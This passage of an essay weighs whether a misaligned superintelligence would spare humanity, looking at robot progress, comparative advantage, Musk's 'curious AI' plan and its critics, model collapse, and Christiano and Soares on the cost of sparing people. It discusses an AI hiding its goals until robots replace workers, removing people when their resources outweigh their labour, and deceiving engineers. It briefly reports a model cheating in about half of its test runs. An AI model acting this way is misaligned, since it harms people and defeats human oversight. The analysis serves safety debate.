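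The pace of improvement matters more than these scores. The robotics company XDOF tests AI on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, repeating each task 30 times. 量子位, in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), reports that the average success rate rose from 19.6 percent with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had done before in this test. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that the relative capability of the best robot controllers grew more than ninefold in three months, after growing 2.4-fold in the previous twelve. If the pace since September held for another year, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots, at about $12 each. Three months is a short time to extrapolate from, and Playground adds that robots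 are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

None of these tests resembles repairing a turbine or servicing the machines that print circuits on advanced chips. An AI that wanted to live without people would need robots for every essential job, and a single missing skill could stop a whole factory. It would also need enough robots. If a million capable robots could build more of themselves and doubled in number every year, there would be a billion after ten years, or after 30 if each doubling took three years. The AI could therefore still depend on people for many years after the first robots had the necessary skills, unless it found a much faster route, such as the microscopic machines that Yudkowsky imagines.

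Even while an AI still depends on people for physical work, that dependence protects workers with the right skills rather than humanity as a whole. Suppose an AI needed ten million people to keep its power stations and factories running, and each of them needed ten others to provide food, medicine, schooling and so on. The total would be 110 million people, less than 2 percent of the world's population. The AI might need fewer if it stockpiled spare parts and shut down the machines it could do without.

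People could try to bargain by refusing to build the robots that would replace them, but they would have to know what the AI was planning and act together. An AI that hid its goals could wait while companies competed to automate their own factories to save money. It would then lose interest in human workers, as Bostrom described, once it no longer expected their cooperation to help. An AI's physical dependence on people gives them time, perhaps including time to discover that it is misaligned, but no reason to expect that it will keep them once robots can take over.

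### Trading with a better producer

An AI that could do every job better than people might still gain by trading with them, because of comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in producing something when it gives up less of other output to produce it than its trading partner would, even if it is worse at producing everything. Econlib's *Comparative Advantage* uses the example of the basketball player Michael Jordan, who might also be the world's fastest typist. An hour he spent typing would be an hour without basketball. Someone who types slowly and plays no basketball gives up much less by typing.

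The same reasoning applies to a person and an AI. Suppose both can design layouts for chips or translate texts:

| | Layouts in an hour | Translations in an hour | Layouts given up for each translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The AI is 1,000 times as productive as the person at layouts and 100 times as productive at translation. If it needs 10 translations, it can make them itself in 36 seconds, the time it takes to make 10 layouts. The person needs an hour for the same translations and could have made one layout in that time. The person's hour is therefore worth up to 10 layouts to the AI, and the person gains from any price above 1 layout. At a price of 5, the AI ends up with 5 more layouts than if it had done the translations itself, and the person has 5 layouts instead of 1.

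This works however large the AI's lead is, so it is an attractive reason for optimism. But the AI must want translations, or something else at which people are less far behind. If it wants only layouts, an hour of human work is worth one layout at most. The AI's time must also be scarce, because otherwise it could make the translations itself without giving anything up.

Dealing with people must also take little of the AI's time. If it takes the AI more than 36 seconds to explain the job, check the translations and correct them, the trade isn't worth making. Steve Newman argues in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that an AI could finish many jobs in less time than it would take to explain them to a person. He adds that human work would often be worse as well as slower. Nobody would choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, or a human delivery driver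 if AI drove much more safely.

Quality matters most when the work uses up something valuable. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) imagines a toddler who offers to make dinner from $77 worth of ingredients. The toddler's time costs almost nothing, but a sensible cook would still refuse because the ingredients would probably be wasted. Human work might likewise have negative value to an AI if it wasted materials worth more than what it produced.

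### Whether the wage would cover food

Even when trade is profitable, the wage may be too low to live on. The AI, or whoever owns it, would never pay a person more than it costs to have the AI do the same work. If an hour of the translator's work saves 36 seconds of AI time, and AI time costs $10 an hour, the most anyone would pay for that hour is 10 cents. If AI time costs $10,000 an hour because it has valuable uses elsewhere, the translator could earn up to $100 an hour.

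In a 2024 essay that Newman quotes at length, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that even if AI becomes better than people at every conceivable task, it is possible, perhaps even likely, that most people will have well-paid jobs, many of them much like today's. He expects AI time to be expensive because something, such as the supply of chips, will always limit the number of AIs, and their owners will use them where they are most valuable. A commenter on Newman's post adds that if every AI were busy on fusion power or curing diseases, taking one away to do ordinary work would be very expensive, so people would do that work instead.

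Simon Lermen disputes the assumption that AIs would be scarce in a 2025 post responding to a website by Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind. The site shows how to divide tasks between ten people and ten AIs to produce as much as possible. Lermen objects that the number of AIs would not stay at ten, because developers can run more copies and keep building hardware for them. In the translation example, this would push the price of AI time down towards the cost of running another copy. If that cost were $10 an hour, the translator's maximum wage would drop from $100 to 10 cents.

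Lermen also objects that people have a biological minimum wage, because they need food, space and oxygen whether or not their work pays for them. Lermen adds that the site assigns people jobs such as making artisan furniture and giving other people therapy, but an AI would want neither for itself. People could still trade with each other if an AI bought nothing from them, but only if they kept the land and energy they needed.

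A reply published soon afterwards defends Krier, who had acknowledged that comparative advantage would not be enough to make people flourish. It accuses Lermen of attacking a position nobody held, and maintains that the theory applies in virtually all circumstances. But it agrees with Lermen on the practical question. The theory shows who should do which job to maximize output, but not what anyone will earn. About 20 percent of people in Africa are undernourished, for example, although each has a comparative advantage in something. If AI labour became cheap enough, human wages could approach zero and the theory would still be true.

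I think the reply is right about the theorem, but Lermen is right that the theorem offers little protection. This matters for the remedies the reply proposes, such as a basic income or sharing AI companies' profits with everyone. The reply explicitly leaves aside AIs that kill people, so its remedies are for a world where governments can still tax whoever owns the machines.

Smith also assumes that people can control AI. He concedes that AI could become so valuable that its owners bid up the price of energy until people could no longer afford electricity, manufactured goods or food. He then says that most governments would prevent this by taxing the owners or limiting how much energy AI can use. As Newman observes, this replaces an economic argument with a political one. The political argument may be good, but a government could impose such limits on a misaligned superintelligence only if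 it already controlled the system.

Defenders of Smith's view can also cite history. By one common estimate, workers have received 50 to 60 percent of total income for at least 200 years, even though machines have taken over almost all the tasks that people did in 1800. Automation made goods cheaper, and people spent the savings on other things that took human work to produce. Automation also created new jobs and gave each worker more equipment. Population growth and better transport brought ordinary workers into competition with millions of more talented people, yet ordinary workers' incomes rose.

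This record is good evidence that automation need not make people poor, but it is weaker evidence about an AI that can do everything. Talented people need as much food as anyone else, and it takes about 20 years to produce another talented person. Machines have always had human owners, who spent part of their profits on things that other people made. A misaligned AI that controlled its own resources would spend them on its own goals. It would hire people only if that was the cheapest way to get something it wanted, and nothing in the last 200 years shows how often that would happen.

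### When removal pays more

A superintelligence with no respect for property could take what people have, instead of trading with them or leaving them alone. In the translation example, suppose the food, land and energy that keep the translator alive for each hour of work could instead run the AI for three minutes, enough time for it to make 50 layouts. The translator's work is worth at most 10 layouts, so the AI does better by getting rid of the translator, even though trade was profitable.

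The three-minute figure is invented, but a rough calculation suggests it may be too low. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. A solar farm on that land, averaging 10 watts per square metre, would supply 20 kilowatts, enough to run the AI in the example for 12 minutes in every hour even if it used 100 kilowatts. However, an AI would have little reason to take farmland while it still had empty desert to build on. It would have reason to take the resources people use only when better ones ran short, or when people stood in the way of something it wanted to build.

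Removing people also takes effort and risk, so the AI has to weigh a single cost against a benefit that lasts. The comparison uses five quantities, all measured in output that the AI values:

- w is the yearly value of people's work.
- t is the yearly cost of dealing with people, for example by instructing and supervising them.
- r is the yearly value of the resources people use.
- K is the one-off cost of removing them, including the risk that the attempt fails.
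- d is the discount rate, the share by which the AI values output less for each year that it has to wait.

Wages do not appear separately because people spend them on the resources that r already counts. A gain of x every year, forever, is worth x/d today. At a discount rate of 5 percent, for example, receiving 1 layout a year is worth as much as receiving 20 layouts now. If the AI keeps people, it therefore gains (w − t)/d. If it removes them, it gains r/d but pays K. Keeping people is better when

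(w − t)/d > r/d − K.

Multiplying both sides by d and moving K to the left gives the general condition:

w − t + dK > r.

With w = 10, t = 1 and r = 50, people's work is worth 9 after costs, so the AI keeps them only if dK exceeds 41. At a discount rate of 5 percent, removing people would have to cost more than 820, or over 16 years' worth of the resources they use. At 1 percent, it would have to cost more than 4,100, or 82 years' worth. A more patient AI is therefore more dangerous, because it can wait longer for the resources to repay the cost of removing people.

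Progress in AI also worsens people's position. Suppose the AI becomes twice as fast at both layouts and translations. Ten human translations now save it only 18 seconds, but it can still make 10 layouts in that time, so w does not change. In three minutes, however, it can now make 100 layouts, so r doubles. A more capable AI would probably also find people easier to remove, which would reduce K.

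The condition compares two options, keeping people and removing them, but there are others in between. An AI could keep a few skilled workers and remove everyone else, because w and r differ from person to person. It could also force people to work and give them just enough to survive. Few would regard that as a good outcome, even though people would be alive and useful.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong uses a similar example in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, they get two hamburgers for the energy they would have used to make one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. The AI saves 10 joules by trading, but it would gain 10,000 joules, enough to make 500 videos, by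 stealing the person's energy.

Armstrong concludes that the AI would try to seize the person's energy even if its chance of success were only one in 50,000. That seems too pessimistic by his own figures. Over a day in which the person makes 100 videos, trade saves the AI 1,000 joules, while theft would bring it a million. If the AI would lose only that day's trade by failing, theft would be worth attempting only if the chance of success were better than one in 1,000. This correction hardly affects his argument, because one in 1,000 is still a very low threshold for a superintelligence.

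Armstrong disputes the assumption that property is secure. He says comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade with people if guarantees already protect them, but the prospect of trade doesn't make them secure without such guarantees. Legal rights or rival AIs might provide these guarantees by raising K in the condition above.

Armstrong explains why we should take little comfort from the fact that powerful countries often trade with weak ones instead of conquering them. Much of a country's wealth is in its people and infrastructure, and an invader would have to win over the people and rebuild the infrastructure. Countries also fear losses in war, rarely plan for the distant future, and have citizens who may object. An AI that could replace the workers and rebuild the infrastructure more easily would have fewer of these reasons to hold back.

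Even among people, trade has not always prevented dispossession. Europeans traded with Native Americans on a large scale, especially for furs, and Massachusetts for a time accepted wampum, beads made from shells, as legal money, but colonists still took most of the land. Yudkowsky, as quoted in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, says that the labour of Native Americans wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on. On this account, the condition w − t + dK > r failed because r was too large and K too small.

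Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to sunlight. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, the same share as $77 out of a $170 billion fortune. An AI that could collect the rest might hardly notice the lack of Earth's share. But the theory of comparative advantage doesn't imply that people would turn that light into more of what the AI wants than the AI could. A superintelligence might leave Earth its sunlight because it cared slightly about people, rather than because they were useful to it.

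### What ants could sell

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. The usual explanation is that ants are too weak and simple to have anything we want that we couldn't just take. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, disputes this explanation in *We don't trade with ants* (2023).

Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, guarding crops against other insects, or carrying glue into cracks that no hand can reach. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, so people could hire it for around $5 in sugar. The colony could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, where a human cleaner would cost about $35 an hour. Stealing from the ants would gain people far less, since they own only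 some dirt and tiny bits of food.

Grace thinks people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. We can't tell ants what we want or promise them anything in return, and they may lack the memory to keep a promise from five minutes earlier. An AI could talk to people, and simple bargains would be possible even if it had concepts that no human could grasp. For example, if people could tell ants that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen, both sides would benefit.

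This is a convincing reply to the claim that a large difference in power makes trade impossible, but it is less helpful on whether people would have anything to sell. Ants can do things that people can't, and Grace accepts that AI will eventually be able to do everything people do. She writes that people will then be less useful to AI than ants could be to us if ants could talk. She expects people to keep some niche uses for a while, because an AI might become very powerful before it could do every human job.

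People could also offer to get out of the way, like the ants in the kitchen. One commenter on Lermen's post argues similarly that supplying mosquitoes with stored animal blood might cost less than wiping them out, so if mosquitoes could agree to stop biting, they and people would both be better off. Another commenter answers that the comparison doesn't hold for a superintelligence, which would bear the cost of killing people only once and then have their resources more or less forever. In the terms used above, the AI would prefer to pay people to get out of the way only if the yearly payment was below dK, so a patient AI that could easily remove people would offer them very little.

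An agreement to leave also works only if there is somewhere to go. Ants that move out of a kitchen can live in the garden, but people who gave up all of Earth's land and energy to an expanding AI would have nowhere to live. They would have to keep some of the land and energy the AI wanted, and could sell the rest only once.

### What horses lacked

In *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (Marginal Revolution, 2012), the economist Tyler Cowen asks where the theory fails for horses. He quotes an account of how engines, particularly tractors, reduced the need for draft horses. Owners sold many of them for meat, and several breeds declined sharply. This is puzzling if the theory guarantees a place for even the least productive worker.

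*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that the theory of comparative advantage never covered horses. It uses the economist David Ricardo's example of England and Portugal, which each need one unit of cloth and one of wine. England takes 100 hours to make the cloth and 120 to make the wine, while Portugal takes 90 and 80. If England makes both units of cloth, Portugal makes both units of wine, and they exchange one unit of each, England saves 20 hours of work and Portugal saves 10. Either country can also refuse a bad price and make its own cloth and wine instead.

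If a dictator in England had conquered Portugal, the most efficient division of work would have been the same, but whether the Portuguese benefited would have depended entirely on the dictator. Horses were in this position because their owners could keep them from refusing a bad bargain and living by themselves. On this account, comparative advantage helps only those who own themselves and can choose to be left alone. Armstrong also disputes this assumption of ownership, which here covers bodies as well as energy.

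A commenter on the post puts the horse population of the United States at about 20 million in 1912, 4.5 million in 1959 and 6.65 million today. Counts that include mules fell further, from more than 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. Both series support the comparison, although the commenter raises the recovery as an objection to it. The country still has only a third as many horses as in 1912, and people keep them largely for the pleasure of riding rather than for transport.

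Economists who think human labour will keep its value reject the comparison for other reasons. Engines could do almost everything horses did, but these economists doubt that AI will replace people as completely. Chess programs have long played better than any human, yet there are still professional chess players. Unlike horses, people can also learn to use new machines, own them, and spend the profits on what other people make.

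These differences are good reasons to expect that people will fare better under ordinary automation than horses did when tractors replaced them. But each may disappear with a misaligned superintelligence. Professional chess survives because human fans want to watch human players, and an AI need not share that taste. A person who uses a machine is valuable only while the machine works better with a person than without one. And people would lose their ownership of the machines if AIs took control.

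People could still try to make themselves more useful, as the pessimist's argument advises. In the example, with t = 1, r = 50 and no cost of removal, their work would have to be worth more than 51 layouts an hour, so the translator would need to work over five times as fast. When the AI doubled its own speed, their work would have to be worth more than 101. Similarly, breeders in the 19th century produced larger and stronger draft horses to pull heavier loads, but farmers replaced those horses too when tractors made plowing cheaper.

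## Whether an AI would keep people because they interest it

Americans still keep millions of horses, largely because they enjoy riding them. An AI that no longer needed human work might also keep people for reasons of its own. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, Tesla and the AI company xAI, has based a safety plan on one such reason, that people are interesting.

### Musk's plan

Musk described the plan in an online talk in July 2023, soon after he founded xAI. Shin (2023) reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* that he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He preferred this to programming an AI with moral rules, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI that had learned what good behavior was might switch to doing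 the opposite.

He gave a fuller version in February 2026, in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Elon Musk*. The argument has four steps:

1. An AI with the mission of understanding the universe has to exist, be curious and hold true beliefs. It will therefore want intelligence to last and spread.
2. One of the things it will want to understand is what becomes of humanity.
3. Killing everyone would gain it very few extra robots or solar cells, and it would lose the chance to see how humanity develops.
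4. It will therefore keep people and help them to expand.

The third step is the best part of the argument. Earth receives so little of the Sun's energy that an AI with the rest of the Solar System would learn hardly anything more by taking our share. Interest adds a yearly value v to the left side of the previous section's condition for keeping people, which becomes w + v − t + dK > r. If the AI wants understanding and already has plenty of resources, r is small, and even a modest v could outweigh it.

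The fourth step did not convince Patel. People also try to understand the universe, he said, but they aren't helping chimpanzees to expand. Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees, but "we actually have made protected zones for chimpanzees". Patel also asked why an AI would not find robots more interesting than people. Musk answered that a few more copies of the same robot would be less interesting than seeing how humanity might evolve. Patel then suggested that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot and give them their own star systems, while people stayed on Earth. People would then survive, but the AI would not be helping them to expand. Musk spoke only of probabilities.

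The demand for truth has a similar gap. Musk warns that training an AI to believe contradictions could drive it insane, like the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL was ordered to take astronauts to a monolith without letting them know what it was, and concluded that it should deliver them dead. But an AI with true beliefs can still lie. Patel pointed out that an AI could design a rocket engine that human engineers couldn't check and then deceive them about it. Musk answered that developers need much better tools for tracing an AI's thoughts. His own company still has work to do, since its model Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs in Gray Swan's tests.

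### Chimpanzees and control

Musk does not expect people to control a superintelligence. In July 2025 he thought AI would "most likely" be good for humanity, and Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that he wanted to be there to see it either way. A year later he told The Economist that people would probably not be in charge in ten years. According to a transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he found people being in charge as hard to imagine as chimpanzees being in charge of humans. He had decided to "look on the bright side", as The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* puts it, partly because he believes nobody can stop AI's progress.

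Musk returned to the comparison in the first episode of a podcast by his biographer Walter Isaacson. Allen (2026), in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*, published other parts of the interview shortly before its release on October 20, 2026. Musk doubted that people could give orders to an AI thousands or even a million times more intelligent than they are. He thought it might not care enough about people to rule them, just as people don't manage the daily lives of chimpanzees. The chimpanzees live in a nature reserve in a Chinese translation by Huxiu (2026), in the jungle in another by TMTPost (2026), and in a forest in a news summary by 快科技 (2026). The difference matters because a reserve has wardens to protect its animals, while a jungle may simply not have been cleared yet.

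In Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk uses apes as a warning, saying that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they "pushed all the other ones into a very small habitat". That is closer to what happened to chimpanzees. They are endangered, with perhaps 170,000 to 300,000 left in the wild, and much of the damage came from farmers, loggers and hunters who had no wish to wipe them out. Reserves exist because some people care about chimpanzees and have the power to restrain those who don't. An AI that ignored people might likewise do them great harm without wishing to wipe them out.

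### Fruit flies and control groups

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Musk's plan within days of the 2023 talk. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), he observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely fare well as a result. He adds that an AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or might make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer as a control group.

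Chimpanzees' close similarity to humans made them interesting, but it also made them good experimental subjects. For decades, laboratories infected them with hepatitis and other diseases. The US National Institutes of Health stopped supporting such research only in 2015.

A curious AI would also have no obvious need for eight billion people. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand, work out the general principles and then run simulations. Statistics supports part of this. A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate the share of humanity with a given trait to within about 3 percentage points, and a sample of a million is enough to estimate it to within about 0.1. An AI interested in general facts about people could therefore learn most of them from a million people, or about one person in 8,000.

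Musk could answer that his AI would want to watch the real future of humanity, which no sample or simulation can replace. It would then have a reason to leave people alone, as naturalists try not to disturb the animals they study. But many naturalists also won't rescue an animal from a predator. An AI with the same attitude might let a plague kill a billion people it could have cured, because helping would spoil the observation.

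Even an AI that enjoyed watching people flourish might eventually lose interest. Alexander notes that scientists have sometimes built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to other experiments, such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown.

### What counts as interesting

These objections assume that developers can make an AI curious, which Alexander doubts. Training can reward an AI for acting curious, but many different goals would produce the same actions. He imagines an AI that discovers lost Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It passes every test of curiosity, but it has learned to want certainty about the position of every atom in the Solar System. Once it is powerful enough, it destroys the Solar System, because an empty one leaves it nothing to be uncertain about.

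Another of his examples is an AI that measures interest by complexity. People are more complex than moon rocks, but random noise is more complex than people. Information theory measures complexity by how hard something is to predict. A random letter carries about 4.7 bits, while a letter of ordinary English carries about one, because earlier letters make it easier to guess. By this measure, a page of gibberish contains four to five times as much information as a page of Shakespeare.

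Researchers have seen a simple AI make this mistake. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues rewarded AI agents for finding things they could not predict. This worked well in many video games. But when they put a television in a maze and let the agent change channels at random, the agent took much longer to learn its way through, because it kept earning rewards for channels it could not predict.

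The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber has a better definition, in which something is interesting to an agent if the agent is learning to describe it more briefly. Suppose an AI needs 400,000 bits to store its records about people, then discovers a pattern that lets it store the same records in 390,000. Its reward is the 10,000 bits it saved. It gets no reward for studying random noise, which contains no patterns to discover, or a subject it already understands as well as it can. Such an AI would find people interesting only while it was getting better at predicting them.

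Alexander therefore prefers an AI that follows orders. If its owner orders it to be curious and it starts dissecting people, the owner can tell it to stop. An AI whose final goal is curiosity would have no reason to listen. Alexander admits that nobody can yet reliably train an AI to have either disposition, but people can at least practice training obedience on today's models, which already do office work. He also fears that an AI with almost the right kind of curiosity would be unusually horrible to live with.

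### Symmetry, chickens and museum pieces

Schmidhuber also believed that an AI that preferred simplicity would love humans because they are so good at simplifying things. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, report this in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they call this a remarkably common kind of mistake and say that Musk makes it too.

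Yudkowsky and Soares argue against this idea by imagining an AI that loves symmetry. The AI would have better options than sparing people for their symmetrical bodies and the many wheels they make. It could turn the same atoms into more symmetrical objects, or into factories that make wheels faster. Even if it had an odd taste for human symmetry, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the clones with as few resources as possible. They think truth and beauty seem like safer goals than symmetry only because the words sound nicer.

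Chickens show what can happen to a species that is the best source of something. People have no more efficient way to make eggs, so there are billions of chickens, and farms keep many of them in miserable conditions because that is cheaper. Breeders have also changed the birds so much that some grow breasts too heavy for them to walk. The main pressure for better treatment comes from people who care about chickens, not from demand for eggs.

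This is a strong argument against hoping that people will do well as a by-product of some other goal. It is less decisive against a goal about actual people. Someone who wants to know how their own children's lives turn out would not accept clones or a simulation instead, and an AI that wanted to see the free development of this particular civilization could not get that from a farm. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI with other preferences about people might treat them well. But an interest that covers real people, their freedom and their health is very close to caring about them, and training would have to get all of those details right.

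Interest in people as history would protect them even less. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might preserve human brains or keep a digital record of how people's atoms used to be arranged. Unlike living people, who can change their minds, a record stays the same and needs no food or land. In the survival story they find most plausible, an AI sells such a record to distant aliens, who run digital copies of people in a kind of zoo.

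The great auk, a large flightless seabird, shows how interest in a species can lead people to kill it. Hunters killed most of the birds for meat, oil and feathers. As the auk became rarer, museums and collectors became more eager to own one, and a stuffed bird was enough for them. In 1844, fishermen killed the last known breeding pair on an island off Iceland because a dealer wanted specimens.

### Learning without wonder

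A different hope is that any superintelligence would be curious, whether or not its developers planned it, because a mind that never investigated anything would soon fall behind. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* because they think a superintelligence would investigate the world but wouldn't need to enjoy doing so.

An AI could instead calculate the value of information, meaning how much better its decisions would be, on average, if it knew the answer to a question. Suppose an AI notices a discolored patch of ground. From experience, it estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that something worth 5,000 points lies underneath, so digging gains it 5 points on average. The AI digs if the effort would lose it 2 points, but not if it would lose it 10. A curious person might dig in both cases. The AI can also set aside time for questions with no obvious use, if such questions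 have often turned out to matter.

An AI of this kind would study people as long as the results helped it with something else. For example, it would want to know how they might resist it, but would lose interest once they could not. It also wouldn't need to get bored and look for novelty. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe, then make the best one forever.

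The two authors don't claim that every AI will work like this. Evolution gave people a love of discovery because exploring was useful, and the authors accept that training might do the same to language models. They also think an AI that started out curious might replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation. That seems right only if the AI valued discoveries for their results. If it valued discovery for its own sake, it would have the same reason to protect its curiosity as it would any other final goal.

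Musk also doesn't need curiosity to arise by itself, because he wants to train it into his AI. The objection is stronger against people who expect any superintelligence to find humans fascinating, whoever builds it.

### Data that only people can produce

Even if people did not fascinate an AI, they could matter to it by producing information that it needed and could not produce itself. This is the strongest version of the argument from interest, because there is experimental evidence that AI models get worse without human data.

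In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second model on the first one's output, and so on. The models gradually lost rare words and facts and added new mistakes, until they produced nonsense. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

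This sounds like a reason for an AI to keep people writing. But the models did much better when the researchers kept a tenth of the original articles in each round of training. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what happens if each generation adds its output to the existing data instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error after n generations n times as large as after the first. Adding to the data multiplies the error by only

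1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is 10 times as large with replacement and about 1.55 times as large without it. The remedy is to keep the old human data, and an AI could do that without keeping the humans.

Later work has found that well-prepared artificial data can even improve training. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Feiyang Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of data. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third AI-rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster, and training only on AI-generated textbooks gave worse results in many areas. So human text was still valuable in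 2025, but as a stock of existing material.

An AI can also do without human examples when something other than a person can check its answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a language model set itself programming puzzles, solve them and run the code to check its answers. The model improved at both programming and mathematics. It beat similar models that had practiced on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people, although it had first learned language from human text.

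The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues support the same conclusion, since Claude wrote and revised the advice that improved its own behavior, but people had written the standard it used for the revisions. In mathematics the standard can be a proof checker, and in engineering it can be an experiment. Musk told Patel that "reality is the best verifier", which is a good reason to think a superintelligence could learn physics without us.

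People might still contribute original ideas, but this advantage already looks doubtful. When Chen and colleagues gave their automated researchers human ideas to start from, those ideas did not help. A superintelligence that wanted different points of view could also build minds that differed from each other more than people do.

An AI could not make up the truth about living people, such as what they enjoy, what they will vote for or which songs they will love next year. Companies pay well for such data because they want to sell things to people, and a superintelligence that served people would need it too. But an AI that neither served people nor depended on them would have little use for the data unless it had some other reason to deal with them.

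### Usefulness or interest

People who hope to survive a misaligned superintelligence therefore face a dilemma. It would not need special values to find people useful as workers or as a source of data, since almost any goal can give an AI reason to use people if they are the best means available. But that reason ends once the AI finds a better means, and a superintelligence would be very good at finding one.

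Interest could last longer if it were a final goal. An AI that wanted to watch human history for its own sake would not look for a substitute, and would try to keep that goal from changing. But developers would have to give it the goal, which is an alignment problem. They would face the same difficulties as with any other value, including being unable to test how the AI behaves once it can take over. Musk's plan is therefore a proposal for aligning an AI. Anyone who accepts the first step of the pessimist's argument, that no method will give a superintelligence safe values, has no reason to expect a method that gives it a safe kind of interest.

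Interest in people may not be easier to instill in an AI than care for them. Language models start out by learning to predict what people write, which rewards close attention to human beings, but an AI can predict people well without wanting them to exist, and it could use the same skill to manipulate them. If developers did find a reliable way to give an AI a lasting goal that involved real people, they would do better to choose the people's welfare, because an AI that was only interested in people could satisfy that interest by keeping them in a zoo or a laboratory.

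Trying to be more interesting wouldn't help much either. In the interview with Isaacson, Musk applied the idea to the theory that we live in a computer simulation. According to TMTPost, he argued that whoever runs such simulations would shut down the boring ones, so the important thing is not to become boring. But people don't know what would hold a superintelligence's attention. Historians write more about wars than about quiet decades, and an AI with similar tastes might have reason to start a war.

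## Survival through mild care, bargains or rivalry between AIs

Developers would have to deliberately give an AI a lasting interest in people, but a weaker attachment might arise by accident. An AI that mainly wanted something else could still care slightly about its makers, and that might be enough for it to spare them if doing so took almost none of its resources. An AI that did not care even slightly might keep a bargain with people, or rival AIs might stop it from harming them.

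### How little it would cost to spare people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, posted in 2023, Nate Soares argues that an AI with no concern at all for people would destroy them. One reason is that it could burn living things for energy. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the living world releases about ten times as much energy as sunlight provides to a square metre in a day. An AI that enclosed the Sun to collect its light would also leave Earth to freeze, even if it had no use for anything on Earth. Another reason is that people who had built one superintelligence might build a second, which could threaten the first. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to monitor them closely enough to stop them from ever trying.

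Soares estimates that burning every living thing for fuel would give an AI only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, and the AI could do it just once.

In a comment under the post, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people. Sparing them would mainly slow it down. An AI that built its industry as fast as possible would ruin Earth's climate, and keeping the planet habitable might delay it by about a month. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that the expansion of the universe puts about one in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year. A month's delay would therefore lose an AI about one in 60 billion of them, which is within Christiano's range.

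Guarding against people would also take few resources. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter adds that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, since running them would take little energy compared with what the person's body uses.

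When so few resources are at stake, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would give up far more than that to preserve the environment or honor gods they don't believe in. He expects an AI's preferences to form as messily as human ones, and sees no reason to be confident that it would be indifferent to the civilization that made it. He therefore puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people nearer to 50 percent than to 99.

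That is still an enormous risk, and Christiano thinks other causes are more likely than indifference. AIs at war with each other might kill people in their hurry to win. A fairly weak AI might kill people because it had no safer way to defeat them. An AI might also dislike people, or want to turn Earth in particular into a data center. Another commenter first estimated a 50 percent chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99 percent of people, then lowered it to about 20 percent. These are all guesses, and both Christiano and Soares say they have not thought about the question much.

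Soares replied that the post was only about a completely indifferent AI. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans, but he expects it would then build an improved imitation of humans, which he does not count as survival.

Yudkowsky answered the argument from low cost in a 2024 essay. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius R of 6,371 kilometres. By the time sunlight reaches us, it has spread over a sphere whose radius D is about 149.6 million kilometres. Earth's share of the light is therefore

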